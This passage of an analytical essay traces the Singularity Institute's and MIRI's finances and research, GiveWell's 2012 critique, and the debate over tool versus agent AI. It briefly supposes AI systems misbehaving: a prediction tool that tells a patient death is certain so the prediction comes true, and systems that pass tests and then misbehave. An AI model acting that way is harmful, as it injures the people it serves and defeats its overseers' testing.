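A range of 3% to 28% seems fair for this period, with the true figure probably in the lower half. Even that may be too high for 2011 as a whole. Murray said in a comment on the notes that the current fellows programme would end in March and a "Rationality Bootcamp" would follow from June to August. Three months at $15,000 a month is $45,000, or 5% of the institute's 2011 spending.

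Some of the institute's staff later objected to the interview in comments on a fundraising post by Louie Helm (2011), *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. Muehlhauser said that Murray's answers had not represented the institute well, and Helm said that Murray knew nothing about its finances. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that both Vassar and Willey had sent corrections before the notes came out. The notes give the financial figures only as rough estimates, but Vassar and Willey, both senior managers, had the chance to correct them. The descriptions of each person's work also fit what the institute published later that year.

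According to tax data, pay for executives and other employees made up 31% to 34% of the institute's spending in each year from 2010 to 2012. Even if every employee had worked solely on technical research, their pay would have brought technical research to only about a third of spending, before adding fellows, contractors and payroll costs.

### The argument for building a community first

The institute spent its money this way because it believed that a Friendly AI team would need steady funding and people with an unusual mix of skills, and that hardly anyone in 2000 took the problem seriously enough to provide either. It expected a community to supply donors and recruits, and the research could follow. By the end of 2012, according to the *2012 Winter Matching Challenge*, the community was large enough that "many qualified researchers" were available if the institute could afford to hire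 them.

There is some evidence that this worked. Donations passed $1 million in 2012. In its 2011 plan, the institute called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent", and Murray said that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself through donations. In 2012 the institute held a one-week workshop on an open problem in Friendly AI. The four participants, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, estimated that their progress was worth one to three papers. Bárász was also one of the eight people who provided the matching money for that winter's appeal, so the community had produced at least one person who contributed to both the research and the funding.

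The fundraising evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the money came from a few rich people. Thiel gave $250,000 in the year before the GiveWell interview, equal to a third of all donations in 2010. He began donating before the first Summit and several years before Less Wrong existed. According to the institute's staff, Tallinn became a supporter after he spent several days around the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute its ideas and found no one. A charity with a good argument and an introduction to either man might have raised that money without a conference.

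The obvious alternative was to advertise for mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the problem. The institute could have afforded a few, since it ended 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, enough to pay three people Yudkowsky's salary for a year. It needed to rebuild its reserves after the theft, having begun that year with only about three months' spending in hand. But when Karnofsky asked in February 2011 what it would do with substantially more money, it said it had no immediate plans for any.

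The institute doesn't seem to have tried this alternative properly. Its 2011 plan listed "When hiring, advertise for applications to find the best candidates" among ways to improve the organisation, which suggests that it had usually found people through personal contacts. Nobody knows how many good researchers would have answered an advertisement in 2007, but perhaps very few, given how strange the subject sounded at the time.

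A better defence of the institute is that new researchers would not have known what to work on. The first step in its 2011 research strategy was to "clarify the open problems", and at the end of that year its main work on Friendly AI was still preparing a document listing them. A mathematician hired in 2007 would first have had to find a problem that mathematics could solve. But writing down the open problems is itself research, and a conference with an audience of 900 would not produce that list, so this defence is an argument for doing more research early on.

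The argument also depends on the size of the team. Staff told Karnofsky that a full project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, far more than the institute could raise without many more supporters. Building a community first made sense if that was the goal, but by 2010, and probably by 2007, the institute had enough money for two or three people to start on the theory.

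### What more money would have bought

By the summer of 2011 the institute had a clearer answer to Karnofsky's question. It wrote in its plan that an extra $500,000 a year would pay for two more full-time researchers, a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, large prizes for solving important problems, visiting professorships and workshops. It did not specify how much would go to each. At the salaries it was then paying, the two researchers would have cost less than a third of the total.

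Muehlhauser gave more detail in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), a series of posts that each described one project and estimated its cost. The series covered at least nine varied proposals. It was an improvement for donors, who until then had mostly been able to choose only whether to support the institute as a whole.

One of the larger projects was *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, an open-access encyclopedia that only selected authors could edit, written at about the level of *Scientific American*. Another, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (2012), proposed approaching scientists whose work might lead to human-level AI, such as Shane Legg, Josh Tenenbaum and Henry Markram. Other posts proposed short primers, strategic research, and ways to reach mathematically talented young people.

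Three of the nine came closer to technical research: funding good papers, writing up the open problems in Friendly AI, and building towards a Friendly AI team. The rest would count as movement-building or strategy research, so a donor who funded the whole list in mid-2012 would still have paid for a good deal of preparation. One reader also guessed that the institute would struggle to absorb more than twice its budget at the time.

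### The sale of the Summit

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), which teaches people about new technologies, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name, so that people would stop confusing it with the university, and to keep co-producing the conference for some years. The institute had already moved its rationality training into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, so within a year it had given up two of its main forms of outreach.

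The institute did not announce the Summit's sale price. Its tax data show $332,324 from asset sales in 2012, $365,806 in 2013, and none in 2010 or 2011. The Summit probably accounts for most of this, since the institute had little else to sell, but the data don't list the assets sold.

The institute put most of the proceeds from the Summit into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team and could not spend that money on daily operations. If the Summit brought in the full $698,000, the fund received at least $349,000. That was nearly ten times the combined yearly stipends of de Blanc and Rayhawk, and more than the institute's entire 2011 payroll.

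Because this money was set aside, the institute still had to ask donors to cover its running costs. In its winter appeal, which offered to match donations up to $115,000, the institute declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and promised to spend a much larger share of donations on research in 2013. By 9 January donors had given $93,000, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The Friendly AI team did not exist yet, and the institute said only that it would "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent to launch it".

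## GiveWell's case against funding the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. It looked for programmes that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable", a test that suited health charities in poor countries much better than a charity trying to prevent a disaster that had never happened. But some of GiveWell's followers kept asking whether to donate to the Singularity Institute, and between 2010 and 2012 Karnofsky explained at increasing length why he did not recommend it. Some of his reasons concerned technical research on AI safety and others concerned only this institute, so a donor could accept either set without the other.

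### From a blog post to an essay

In *Singularity Summit*, a short post on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, he told them that he accepted many of their most controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted whether their work would help. Since they had no immediate plans for more money, he asked whether he should tell their existing donors that the institute was, in investing terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

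That May, Karnofsky put the same doubts to Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn, who put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", said it was clearly more valuable for the institute to build tools than to raise awareness. He suggested "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. But he thought the institute had enough funding for what it was doing. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on their call and suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to whatever people eventually built.

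In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on Less Wrong. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute authorised three, totalling 13,940 words. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote a general reply and a list of recent improvements, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a reply on "tool" AI.

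| Karnofsky's claim | What it counts against, if true |
|---|---|
| Nobody could trust a proof of friendliness without testing | Research that aims at such a proof |
| The institute neglected "tool" AI | The same research, and the institute's choice of it |
| The institute lacked impressive achievements | This institute |
| A tiny chance of a vast benefit does not justify a gift | Any charity whose donors rely on that argument |
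| Withholding money might serve the mission better | Giving to this institute in 2012 |

### Proof without testing

The institute hoped to work out which goals a superhuman AI should have and to show mathematically that it would keep them. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might be valid but rest on a bad definition of safety. Even with a good definition, the AI's model of the world might have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of proving systems secure.

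Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard. Yudkowsky objected that the institute had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. The proof would show that an AI would keep the same goals each time it rewrote its own code. He thought an AI without such a proof was certain to fail, and one with it might work if its designers had also chosen the right goals. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something.

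Karnofsky's emphasis on testing has held up well. Nobody has proved a modern AI system friendly in this sense, and much technical safety research now consists of experiments on trained models, in which researchers look for a fault, change the training and test again. His 90% figure is still a guess, because nobody has built the all-powerful machine he described. Part of Yudkowsky's worry also remains, since a system can pass every test and then misbehave in a situation nobody tested.

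The objection is a reason to fund experiments rather than proofs, so it doesn't justify avoiding technical research altogether. It was a better reason to wait in 2012 than it would be now, because researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on.

Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. The terms have mostly gone out of use, but whether an AI has the goals its developers intended is now the central question of alignment research. He was therefore too dismissive of the problem, though perhaps not of the institute's early theory of it.

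### Tool AI as a reason not to donate

Karnofsky's best-known objection distinguished tools from agents, using Google Maps as an example of a tool. The program compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best one to the driver, who can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He thought almost all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so, and he expected AGI to be no different.

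This mattered to donors because a tool with general intelligence could help people solve the friendliness problem. Its users could inspect its reasoning and safely test goals they were considering for an agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory useless. Karnofsky also argued that the institute was encouraging people to build agents, the more dangerous design. He expected the institute's work to increase the risk of extinction, if it had any effect on it.

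In 2011, Tallinn had already argued to Karnofsky that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by connecting "a trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried it out. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

In 2012 Yudkowsky added that a powerful tool would need the same specialists as an agent, because both must model the world and work out what the user wants. A tool that only reports plans can also do harm. If it recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may be unable to check why the sequence should work. If its designers reward it for predictions that come true, it might tell a patient that death is certain, and be right only because the patient then gives up on treatment. Yudkowsky also pointed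 out that plenty of software, such as stability control in cars and programs that trade shares, already acted without asking anyone.

Muehlhauser replied that companies would have strong economic incentives to turn tools into agents. Karnofsky had considered a similar point in his essay, that people might launch an agent to gain power before their rivals. He thought that anyone so reckless would ignore friendliness theory anyway, and that security measures were the way to stop them.

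Events have favoured Tallinn and Muehlhauser. The first widely used language models were close to Karnofsky's tools. A person typed a question, the model produced text, and the person decided what to do with it. Developers then wrote programs that carry out the model's instructions, give it the results and prompt it for the next step, which is very nearly Tallinn's master program. By 2026 companies were selling agents that write and run software, often for hours without a person approving each step. Most of the people who build and use these agents are ordinary businesses that want to save labour, and the leading developers employ safety researchers, so Karnofsky was wrong that people who launched agents would have no use for safety research.

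He was also too hopeful about transparency. A neural network contains no readable list of options and scores, so researchers have had to develop mechanistic interpretability. The institute did not foresee modern agents either. It expected programmers to write an explicit utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, for the AI to maximise. Developers instead train models on large amounts of text and then on feedback, and must find out afterwards what goals, if any, the models have learned.

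Even if Karnofsky had been right about tools, researchers would still have had to work out how to keep a system from acting on its own plans and how to check that its explanations were honest. Donors could have funded that work, so his objection was a reason to ask the institute for different research or to pay someone else to do it.

### The institute's record

Karnofsky also criticized the institute itself. Its staff had published little, and most of their time seemed to go to activities other than AI or theory, as the 2011 budget also suggests. He considered the 2009 theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls. Few experts endorsed the institute's arguments. Its best-known supporters were Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but after hearing both men speak at Singularity Summits, Karnofsky thought they disagreed with its main views.

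Karnofsky wanted the institute to do something difficult that outsiders could judge. In 2011 he had suggested that it develop a commercial product, such as speech recognition or translation software, to bring in money and test whether its staff had the insight they claimed. The staff feared that publishing anything useful for building AGI might be dangerous. Tallinn compared the demand to insisting that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. A successful translation program would have been better evidence of the staff's engineering skill than of their ability to do safety theory. Theorems or papers that outside mathematicians respected would have been a fairer test, but the institute had produced few of them.

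Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft of the essay, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not answered in the institute's writing. He then listed changes since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and records of what large projects cost. In a comment on the essay, he said that many of these ideas came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to find others to do it.

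One reader asked why no outside accountant audited the institute's books. Muehlhauser replied that the institute would first need money for a bookkeeper to put the books in order, and he offered to reserve donations for an audit if donors requested it. The institute's first full audit covered 2016.

These were Karnofsky's best-supported criticisms, and they gave donors good reason to be careful with the institute. They have little bearing on the value of technical safety research, except that donors who wanted to fund it in 2012 had almost no other options.

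### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute's weaknesses hardly mattered. They argued that with all of humanity at stake, even a minuscule chance of success would make it the best charity. Karnofsky compared this argument to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had described. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the victim multiplies probability by harm, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

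Karnofsky gave his mathematical answer in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using a formula Amodei had worked out for him. Suppose a donor's experience suggests that the value of a good deed follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a gift is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine old beliefs with new evidence, weights each figure by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Experience therefore gets a weight of 1, and the claim gets 1/X².

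Adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

The next table compares this with the supporters' method, for a donor who thinks the claim has a 0.01% chance of being correct and that the gift is worth nothing if the claim is wrong.

| Claimed value (X) | Value after the Bayesian adjustment | Value at a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
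| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The supporters' method makes a gift more attractive as the claim gets bigger, while Karnofsky's gives any claim above 1 less weight as it grows, because he assumes the error grows with it. If the error's standard deviation instead stayed at 10, a claim of 1,000 would still be worth about 9.9 after the adjustment. Critics on Less Wrong also argued that a realistic prior would leave more room for extreme values than a bell curve does. Karnofsky replied that his general point did not depend on the bell curve. That is fair, but his formula does, and with a different curve a very large claim could still count for a lot.

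Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky, had raised another objection in the comments on the 2010 blog post. A voter in an American swing state may have only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people would call voting a mugging. Beckstead reasoned that a 1 in 10 million chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would also be worth paying for, and thought that a lifetime of well-chosen donations might achieve this. Karnofsky agreed that low odds were not the problem. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no figure he trusted for the institute's chance of success and could not say that it was above any threshold.

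The institute's staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they too rejected their supporters' argument, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the chance of a large impact was not tiny. Karnofsky answered that Muehlhauser had explained how valuable it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. How likely a donor is to help is still the right question, because a donor may believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and also that a particular gift would barely change that figure.

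Rough estimates can also go wrong in much better-studied fields. GiveWell's follow-up post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, mentioned "major problems" in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for foreign aid. Comparisons of AI safety charities that rely on multiplying guesses are likely to have larger errors.

### Withholding money

For donors determined to reduce existential risk, Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. Having "existential risk" in the fund's name would show the institute, and anyone thinking of starting a rival, that money was available to an organisation that earned it. He did not want to cut off the institute entirely, and thought the case was stronger for some funding than for as much as it had.

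Muehlhauser replied that the institute was improving quickly and needed money to continue, and that reforming it would probably be easier than building a replacement. He also warned that the charity running a donor-advised fund might ignore the donor's wishes, but withdrew that point after looking into it.

Donors as a group did not follow Karnofsky's advice. Donations to the institute rose by 51% in 2012, so its later improvement can't be evidence that withholding donations works. Many of the reforms also came before the essay, though after the 2011 interview, and criticism may have encouraged them. Muehlhauser wrote that "Money wasn't the barrier" to many of them, but even a strategic plan, which costs little to write, required the institute to pay someone to write it. The institute could keep Muehlhauser on the payroll before anyone knew he would become director only because donors had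 given enough for it to take that risk.

A donor who had put money aside in 2012 would have had more choice within about three years, when the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for grants. Waiting would have meant giving up three years of work in a field with very few researchers. Whether waiting was justified depends mainly on how much good research the institute could have produced with the money, and in early 2012 it had given donors little evidence of that.

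### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

In 2011 GiveWell set up a branch to consider any kind of giving, which became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky led it for years and left in April 2024, according to an editor's note on *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016). He kept talking to the institute after the essay, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking its leaders who was doing what. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from being a sceptic of funding work on AI risk to "an advocate".

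His explanation for the lack of expert support changed the most. He had assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to make them, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had little interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and did not necessarily have specific reasons to dismiss the risk.

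Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, since its message was close to the institute's. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky noticed that none of the researchers who criticised the book used his argument about tools. An AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

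He also became less confident about tools, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

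Several of his other views stayed much the same. He still valued feedback and testing, and thought many people concerned about AI gave them too little weight. He still believed in investigating an argument thoroughly before spending money on it, however logical it seemed. He now accepted that the institute's leading staff argued from probabilities of at least 1% or 10% rather than tiny ones, but this did not mean he endorsed the tiny-probability argument. He also did not withdraw his criticisms of the institute's management, though he said it had improved significantly since 2012 and gave this as one reason for his change of mind.

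The change was smaller than the word "advocate" suggests, since the 2012 essay had already called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy. Karnofsky had also come to know many more people who worried about AI, and shared a house with Beckstead. He considered his social circle a minor influence. People find it hard to judge this about themselves, but the reasons he gave were mostly public events that others could check.

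Later events support his new view of the experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes AI safety as having grown from "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. Few experts had examined the problem by 2012, so the lack of endorsements was weak evidence that it wasn't serious. The lack of endorsements was better evidence about the institute's own research, which even sympathetic experts might reject. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess that research directly.

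## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013 to 2026

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013, shortly after selling its annual conference, and made technical research its main activity. For about ten years its researchers worked mostly on the theory of how a highly capable AI should reason. Its leaders then concluded that this work would not succeed in time, and by 2025 MIRI was spending more than twice as much on outreach as on everything it classed as research.

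### The first years of full-time research

The institute spent less at first under its new strategy, because it gave up its conference and rationality training before it had a research team to replace them. Spending fell by 47% in 2013, to $702,093, according to ProPublica's tax data, while donations rose by about a third, leaving a surplus of just over $1 million. Spending did not exceed its 2012 level until 2015.

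| Year | Donations and grants received | Total spending | Staff pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million | $0.30 million |
| 2016 | $2.28 million | $1.76 million | $0.95 million |
| 2018 | $5.52 million | $3.66 million | $1.94 million |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $4.11 million |
| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | $3.98 million |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | $3.54 million |
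| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | $4.31 million |

The pay column leaves out benefits and payroll taxes. It covers managers as well as researchers, whom the returns do not count separately. The best guide to the size of the research team in these years is a 2016 account by Open Philanthropy, then a prospective donor. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, said that a budget of $3 million to $4 million would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI was then spending under $2 million, so its team must have been much smaller. Soares wanted to put any money beyond that budget into prizes for open problems in AI safety. This was a much more definite answer than the institute had given Karnofsky in 2011.

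Small donors were important to MIRI in this period. Soares (2015) reported that 263 people gave $631,957 to the summer appeal, or 38% of that year's spending. The 2016 appeal raised $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of its target, but MIRI made up the difference by the end of the year. Then cryptocurrency prices rose, and some people who had bought early became large donors. MIRI lists one anonymous Ethereum investor as a major contributor in 2017 and another in 2018 and 2021. MIRI passed the last of its three fundraising targets in December 2017 (MIRI, 2017). It received more than $5.8 million that year and spent $2.1 million.

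### Logical induction, an example of the research

The best-known result of this period, logical induction, is about uncertainty in mathematics. If no computer has yet calculated a particular digit of pi, a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and an ideal reasoner would already know it. A real AI has limited computing time, so it must often guess at facts it could in principle work out, including what software, perhaps its own next version, will do. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty.

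In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found a solution that treats beliefs as prices in an imaginary market. Every mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out false. The ticket's price is the AI's current probability that the statement is true. Simple programs act as traders, and the algorithm must set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

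Suppose the algorithm priced every ticket for "this digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader could then buy one for each digit in turn, and about one ticket in ten would pay out.

Average gain per ticket = (0.1 × $1.00) − $0.05 = $0.05

After a million digits the trader would be about $50,000 ahead, and the profit would keep growing. At a price of 15 cents, a trader could make the same profit by selling tickets. The algorithm can prevent both only by moving the price towards 10 cents, the answer a sensible person would give. It does this without being given the frequency of sevens.

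The researchers proved that such an algorithm exists and that its prices come to reflect many other patterns in the same way. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so donors had paid for a definition and a proof rather than working software. The result counts as technical AI safety research, but it has probably not made any AI safer so far, since developers train today's models by quite different methods.

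### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk one of its focus areas by 2016, but its staff found MIRI's research hard to judge. They asked for the institute's best recent work and received five results from the previous 18 months, including logical induction, which was still unpublished. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The selection favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute.

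The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because nobody had written it up and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential for the time being. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole research agenda. Finally, the advisers spent a day discussing the work with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

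They wanted to know how much MIRI's problems mattered for the safety of advanced AI, and how much progress it had made on them. On the first question, most advisers did not think solving the problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement still looks sound, because developers have built all of today's leading systems with deep learning.

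The reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. That output compares poorly with MIRI's total spending of about $2.5 million over 18 months at that time, even though the money also paid for management and for research MIRI did not submit.

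MIRI had predicted that, without time for much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their verdict on its progress is weak evidence. But the same would be true of almost any review of unusual work, and a donor has to decide somehow. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisers, which gives MIRI's view some support.

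Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, equal to 28% of MIRI's spending in 2016, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because its own assessment of the research might be wrong, few other people were working on the problem, and MIRI had just begun a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. Other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and MIRI had written in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that early work. The grant was therefore partly a reward for ideas MIRI had publicised before 2013 and was not an endorsement of its mathematics.

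Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it. It expected to stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research, but it went on to give much more. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

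### Private research and the scaling back

MIRI's spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020, the year its team was largest. It had started hiring experienced programmers at much higher salaries. In 2019 its best-paid employee, Edward Kmett, known for his work on the programming language Haskell, earned $428,513, while Yudkowsky earned $147,697.

Outsiders know little about what the larger team did, because in 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research by default. An employee later explained, in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, that staff had feared their work might speed up progress towards superhuman AI. The fear was reasonable if, as MIRI believed, making an AI safe requires a deep understanding of how minds work, because the same understanding could help someone build one.

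But the policy meant that other researchers could not use the results or find mistakes in them, and that donors could no longer commission the kind of review that Open Philanthropy had carried out. Outsiders also cannot measure the technical share, because the accounts would look the same whether the institute did excellent secret work or none at all. Private research can therefore be counted only as possible research.

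The secrecy doesn't seem to have hidden a success in this case. The same employee described a "research push of 2020/2021" as an ambitious project that involved many people and was based on a speculative idea. The employee said it "resulted in (essentially) nothing", but still thought it had been the right bet. MIRI spent $14.5 million in those two years but has not published how much went to the project.

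Spending then fell by 31% between 2020 and 2022, apparently because the institute lacked a research plan that its leaders believed in. It had enough money. Donors gave $25.8 million in 2021, by far the largest sum in its history, and it ended that year with net assets of $29.6 million, enough for more than four years. More money would not have helped in 2021, although MIRI's budget may have limited its research in 2011 or 2016, as donors often assume is the case for charities.

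### The turn to communications and governance

MIRI still had most of the 2021 money when it changed direction. It put off a planned fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves, and described a new strategy with several new teams (MIRI, 2024). A year later, it wrote that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, and that it had since turned to "raising an alarm" (MIRI, 2025). The 2000 start date overstates the early research, since the institute's 2012 appeal had described its first 12 years as largely movement-building.

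The institute's audits show the shift. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, the *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) gives those for 2024, and the *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* gives the latest. Totals differ slightly from those in the tax returns, partly because the audits include the value of donated office space.

| Year | Total spending | Classed as research | Classed as outreach |
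|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.36 million | $3.58 million (67%) | $0.19 million (4%) |
| 2023 | $7.10 million | $5.10 million (72%) | $0.95 million (13%) |
| 2024 | $6.48 million | $3.25 million (50%) | $1.76 million (27%) |
| 2025 | $7.66 million | $1.76 million (23%) | $3.80 million (50%) |

Technical research fell more steeply than the research column shows, because what MIRI counted as research also changed. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the research programme entirely in terms of technical governance. It lists papers on the limits of AI evaluations, ways to verify international agreements, and how regulators should treat the assumptions behind safety tests. Yet the notes to the accounts still described the institute's work in 2025 as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

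The 2024 research figure also seems to include about $560,000 for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop and whose restricted funds MIRI held. This sum, which is not given in the accounts, is the restricted money released that year minus the funds that were restricted only until a set date. Excluding this forecasting work lowers the upper bound for 2024 from 50% to about 41%.

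Judging from the payroll, a fair guess is that technical research made up 10% to 15% of MIRI's spending in 2024. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and Abram Demski, who all wrote papers in the 2016 review, were still among its best-paid employees that year. Their salaries came to $707,000, or 11% of spending, and other compensation brought the total to $1.07 million, or 17%. Some of that other compensation may not have been for research, and the return does not describe what the three did that year, so the strict lower bound is close to zero.

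It also matters whether MIRI classed Yudkowsky's pay as research or communications. His pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, which was 9% of MIRI's spending that year. His title in 2024 was chair and head researcher, but by late 2025 MIRI counted him among the seven or so members of its communications team.

Much of MIRI's outreach in 2025 concerned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's advertising costs rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025. Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593, and the institute acknowledged that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The book may still have been worth the money as movement-building. MIRI reports that members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, but cautions that nobody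 yet knows how much action will follow.

The governance team's work, which counts as technical governance, had a smaller audience. The team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and studied how inspectors could monitor AI chips. In late 2025 one of its researchers spoke to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board.

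### The argument that research would come too late

Companies are trying to build an AI more capable than any human, while researchers are trying to find out how to make one safe. MIRI reasons that the research can prevent a disaster only if it finishes first, and its leaders came to believe that it would finish much too late.

Suppose companies need 10 years and researchers need 40. Doubling the speed of research would cut the 40 years to 20, which is still a decade too late. An agreement that halted development for 30 years would let the research catch up at its original speed. On these figures, a donor should pay for advocacy even if an agreement is unlikely, because even twice as much progress each year would not finish the research in time.

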